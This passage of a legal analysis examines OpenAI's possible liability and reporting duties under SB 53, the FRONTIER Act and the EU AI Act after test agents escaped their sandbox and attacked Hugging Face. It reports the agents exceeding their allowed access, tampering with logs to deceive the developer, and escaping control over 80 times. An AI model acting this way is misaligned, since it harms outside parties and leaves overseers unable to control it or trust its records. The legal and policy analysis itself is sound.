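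In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI interpreted its safeguards against misalignment as applying only to a model that had long-range autonomy and was in large-scale internal use. The July agents sustained a coordinated attack for days, which is better evidence of autonomy than the proxy tests OpenAI relied on in February. But they worked in separate runs and passed discoveries to one another, so the group may have been capable of long projects even if no single agent was. OpenAI could also argue that an evaluation is not internal use, although this one was large, with 1,200 agents.

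OpenAI's records of how it classified the prototype before July, and which safeguards it assigned to that class, would settle the question. If OpenAI had not yet classified the prototype, the framework might have required very little, because the tests were meant to find out how dangerous the prototype was.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements could also support a claim. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI could rely on the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, though that defense would be harder to make for anything it said after May 26.

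### The state of the art

OpenAI might argue that its test environment was no worse than its rivals', which could be a good defense under a standard of industry consensus. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models attacked other companies during tests.

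It is much weaker under the EU Code of Practice, whose "state of the art" standard goes beyond what developers accept as best practice. A regulator could also look to practice outside AI, where researchers who study malicious software have long run it on machines cut off from other networks. In its account of the lessons it learned, OpenAI describes isolation, strong authentication and giving each user only the access it needs as core security principles that remain vital. Yet OpenAI had issued many agents the same credentials for the package service, and withdrew those credentials from new work only after the July 5 discovery.

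It is less clear whether EU law covered these tests. The duties apply to models that companies place on the EU market, and the prototype was never on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but the agents that used it ran with reduced safeguards. The Commission would have to decide whether that configuration was the same model, and whether the Code's security commitment, which mainly covers protecting models from theft, also requires developers to protect outsiders from their models.

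### A lawsuit by Hugging Face

Hugging Face would have an easier time recovering damages than a victim of the imaginary pandemic, because it would have little trouble proving who caused the harm and OpenAI can afford to pay. International Business Times UK reports that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, and OpenAI has acknowledged its agents' role.

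Computer crime laws would be a poor basis for a suit because they generally require intent or knowledge, and The Record quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as strongly believing that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Product liability also fits poorly because OpenAI had not sold the prototype to anyone. Negligence is the natural claim, and the decision of July 7 would be central here too.

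Even so, Hugging Face might not recover all its losses. California courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial harm. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses that had lost income because of a gas leak near Los Angeles but had suffered no injury or property damage. Hugging Face would therefore want to show that the agents had damaged its systems. Under a 2003 ruling by the same court, *Intel v. Hamidi*, a claim for interference with computers also requires damage or impaired performance. A court would need to know whether the agents disrupted the service or only gained access and copied data.

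OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face's security was partly at fault, because the agents used two flaws in the company's software for processing data sets. If a court assigned Hugging Face 30 percent of the fault for a $10 million loss, Hugging Face would recover $7 million, much as the owner of the *Anna C* bore part of its loss. Strict liability would make the decision of July 7 irrelevant, but Hugging Face would still have to prove its losses, and its own fault might reduce what it recovered.

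Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement but does not appear to have sued. A company that depends on AI developers as customers and partners may prefer not to sue them, which is a weakness of relying on victims to enforce safety.

### Which incidents a developer has to report

The definitions of a reportable incident differ by a few words that matter for this incident. The table compares SB 53 (using the text on AGORA), the FRONTIER Act as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, and the EU rules. The EU column combines the AI Act's definition of a serious incident with the Code's deadlines.

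| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Only if "causing death or bodily injury" | Any "loss of control of such model" | Only if it leads to a listed harm, such as serious harm to property |
| Unauthorized access to model weights | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Any | A serious breach that leads to a listed harm |
| Deception of the developer | Outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The same test | Only if it leads to a listed harm |
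| When the deadline starts to run | On discovering the incident | On learning facts that support a "reasonable belief" that it occurred | On learning that the model was involved |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Report due for the July incident? | Probably not, unless the deception clause applied; then by August 4 | Yes, had it been law, by July 23 at the latest | Uncertain; if so, by July 25 |

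OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and nobody has reported harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The law's clause on deception is therefore the only likely basis for a duty to report.

Greenblatt's account of tampering with logs supports applying that clause. ExploitGym set out to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably does not protect the company. OpenAI could answer that the test encouraged breaking through defenses. It is harder to establish that the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk. OpenAI itself called the agents' abilities a "critical shift in the security landscape", but such a shift does not necessarily make mass casualties or a $1 billion loss more likely. If the clause did apply, the deadline could have been earlier than August 4, depending on when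 staff discovered the deception. The prototype must also count as a frontier model, which requires more than 10²⁶ training operations, and OpenAI has not published the figure.

The public may never learn whether OpenAI filed a report, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. From January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but the information in it will be anonymized and combined.

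The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". A non-lawyer writing on the online forum *LessWrong* thinks that any escape from a test sandbox would qualify (*Congress moves at tech pace*). On that reading, the May observations could have required a report by May 29, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if OpenAI did not have enough facts until July 5, the report would have been due on July 8, the day agents reached the internet again. If OpenAI had reported on July 21, it would have been 13 days late and risked a penalty of up to $13 million, because the bill counts each day as a separate violation.

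A broad definition could produce more reports than officials can easily assess. OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). A federal office that received that many reports from one company might struggle to tell a harmless escape from the start of an attack. SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding most escapes, but officials would then not see a pattern such as the one between May and July. Congress could ask for short notices of every escape and full reports only of those that reached an outside system.

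Whether the EU AI Act required a report depends first on whether the Act covered these models. If it did, the answer depends on whether the agents did "serious harm to property", and on whether that phrase covers a company's data and computer systems. Hugging Face said that the only customer content the agents accessed was five data sets, which suggests limited harm, but it also had to repair its systems. Even if a report was due on July 25, the Commission could not fine OpenAI until August 2. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties were not in force either.

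### Investigations, bills and the California lawsuit

State officials acted before federal officials could rely on any new law. On August 4, MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, had told OpenAI to keep everything related to the intrusion. Those records would be essential to every claim discussed above. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026) mistakenly says that OpenAI had "released" the experimental model. The error matters because a duty that starts at release would not have covered the prototype.

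Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act. According to PYMNTS, citing Reuters, companies would have to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about incidents such as attempts to evade human oversight, and the department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. For the July attack, the seven-day deadline would have fallen on July 27 at the latest. The Hawley–Murphy bill on AI agents, announced in October, fits the incident more directly, because OpenAI knew that its agents might be able to hack. The remaining question under that bill would be whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. Congress has enacted neither bill.

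Bonta's lawsuit, filed in San Francisco in November, is the furthest advanced of the known official actions. According to the Los Angeles Times, he argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. This resembles an argument about reasonable care, although his claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition. The nuisance claim would require the court to weigh the potential harm against the social value of the testing. OpenAI can plausibly say that testing for hacking ability protects the public, but the state objects only to how it tested.

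The complaint also alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 loss-of-control incidents public before the suit. It cites other episodes, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant per proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, so the court orders and the recovery of profits matter more. California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other statutes, which could in principle include SB 53, but press accounts of the complaint mention no such claim.

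OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards, published detailed reports and cooperated with the attorney general. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem remains unknown. No court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, and no regulator appears to have announced a finding under SB 53 or the EU AI Act.

METR wants independent investigators to establish the facts after incidents like this one. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists some of METR's questions, such as which safeguards were active, whether agents took active steps to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior. The answers about safeguards would help a court judge how careful OpenAI was, and those about deception would help determine whether SB 53 required a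 report. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, longer than any of the reporting deadlines, and suggests that narrower early inquiries could establish the basic facts.
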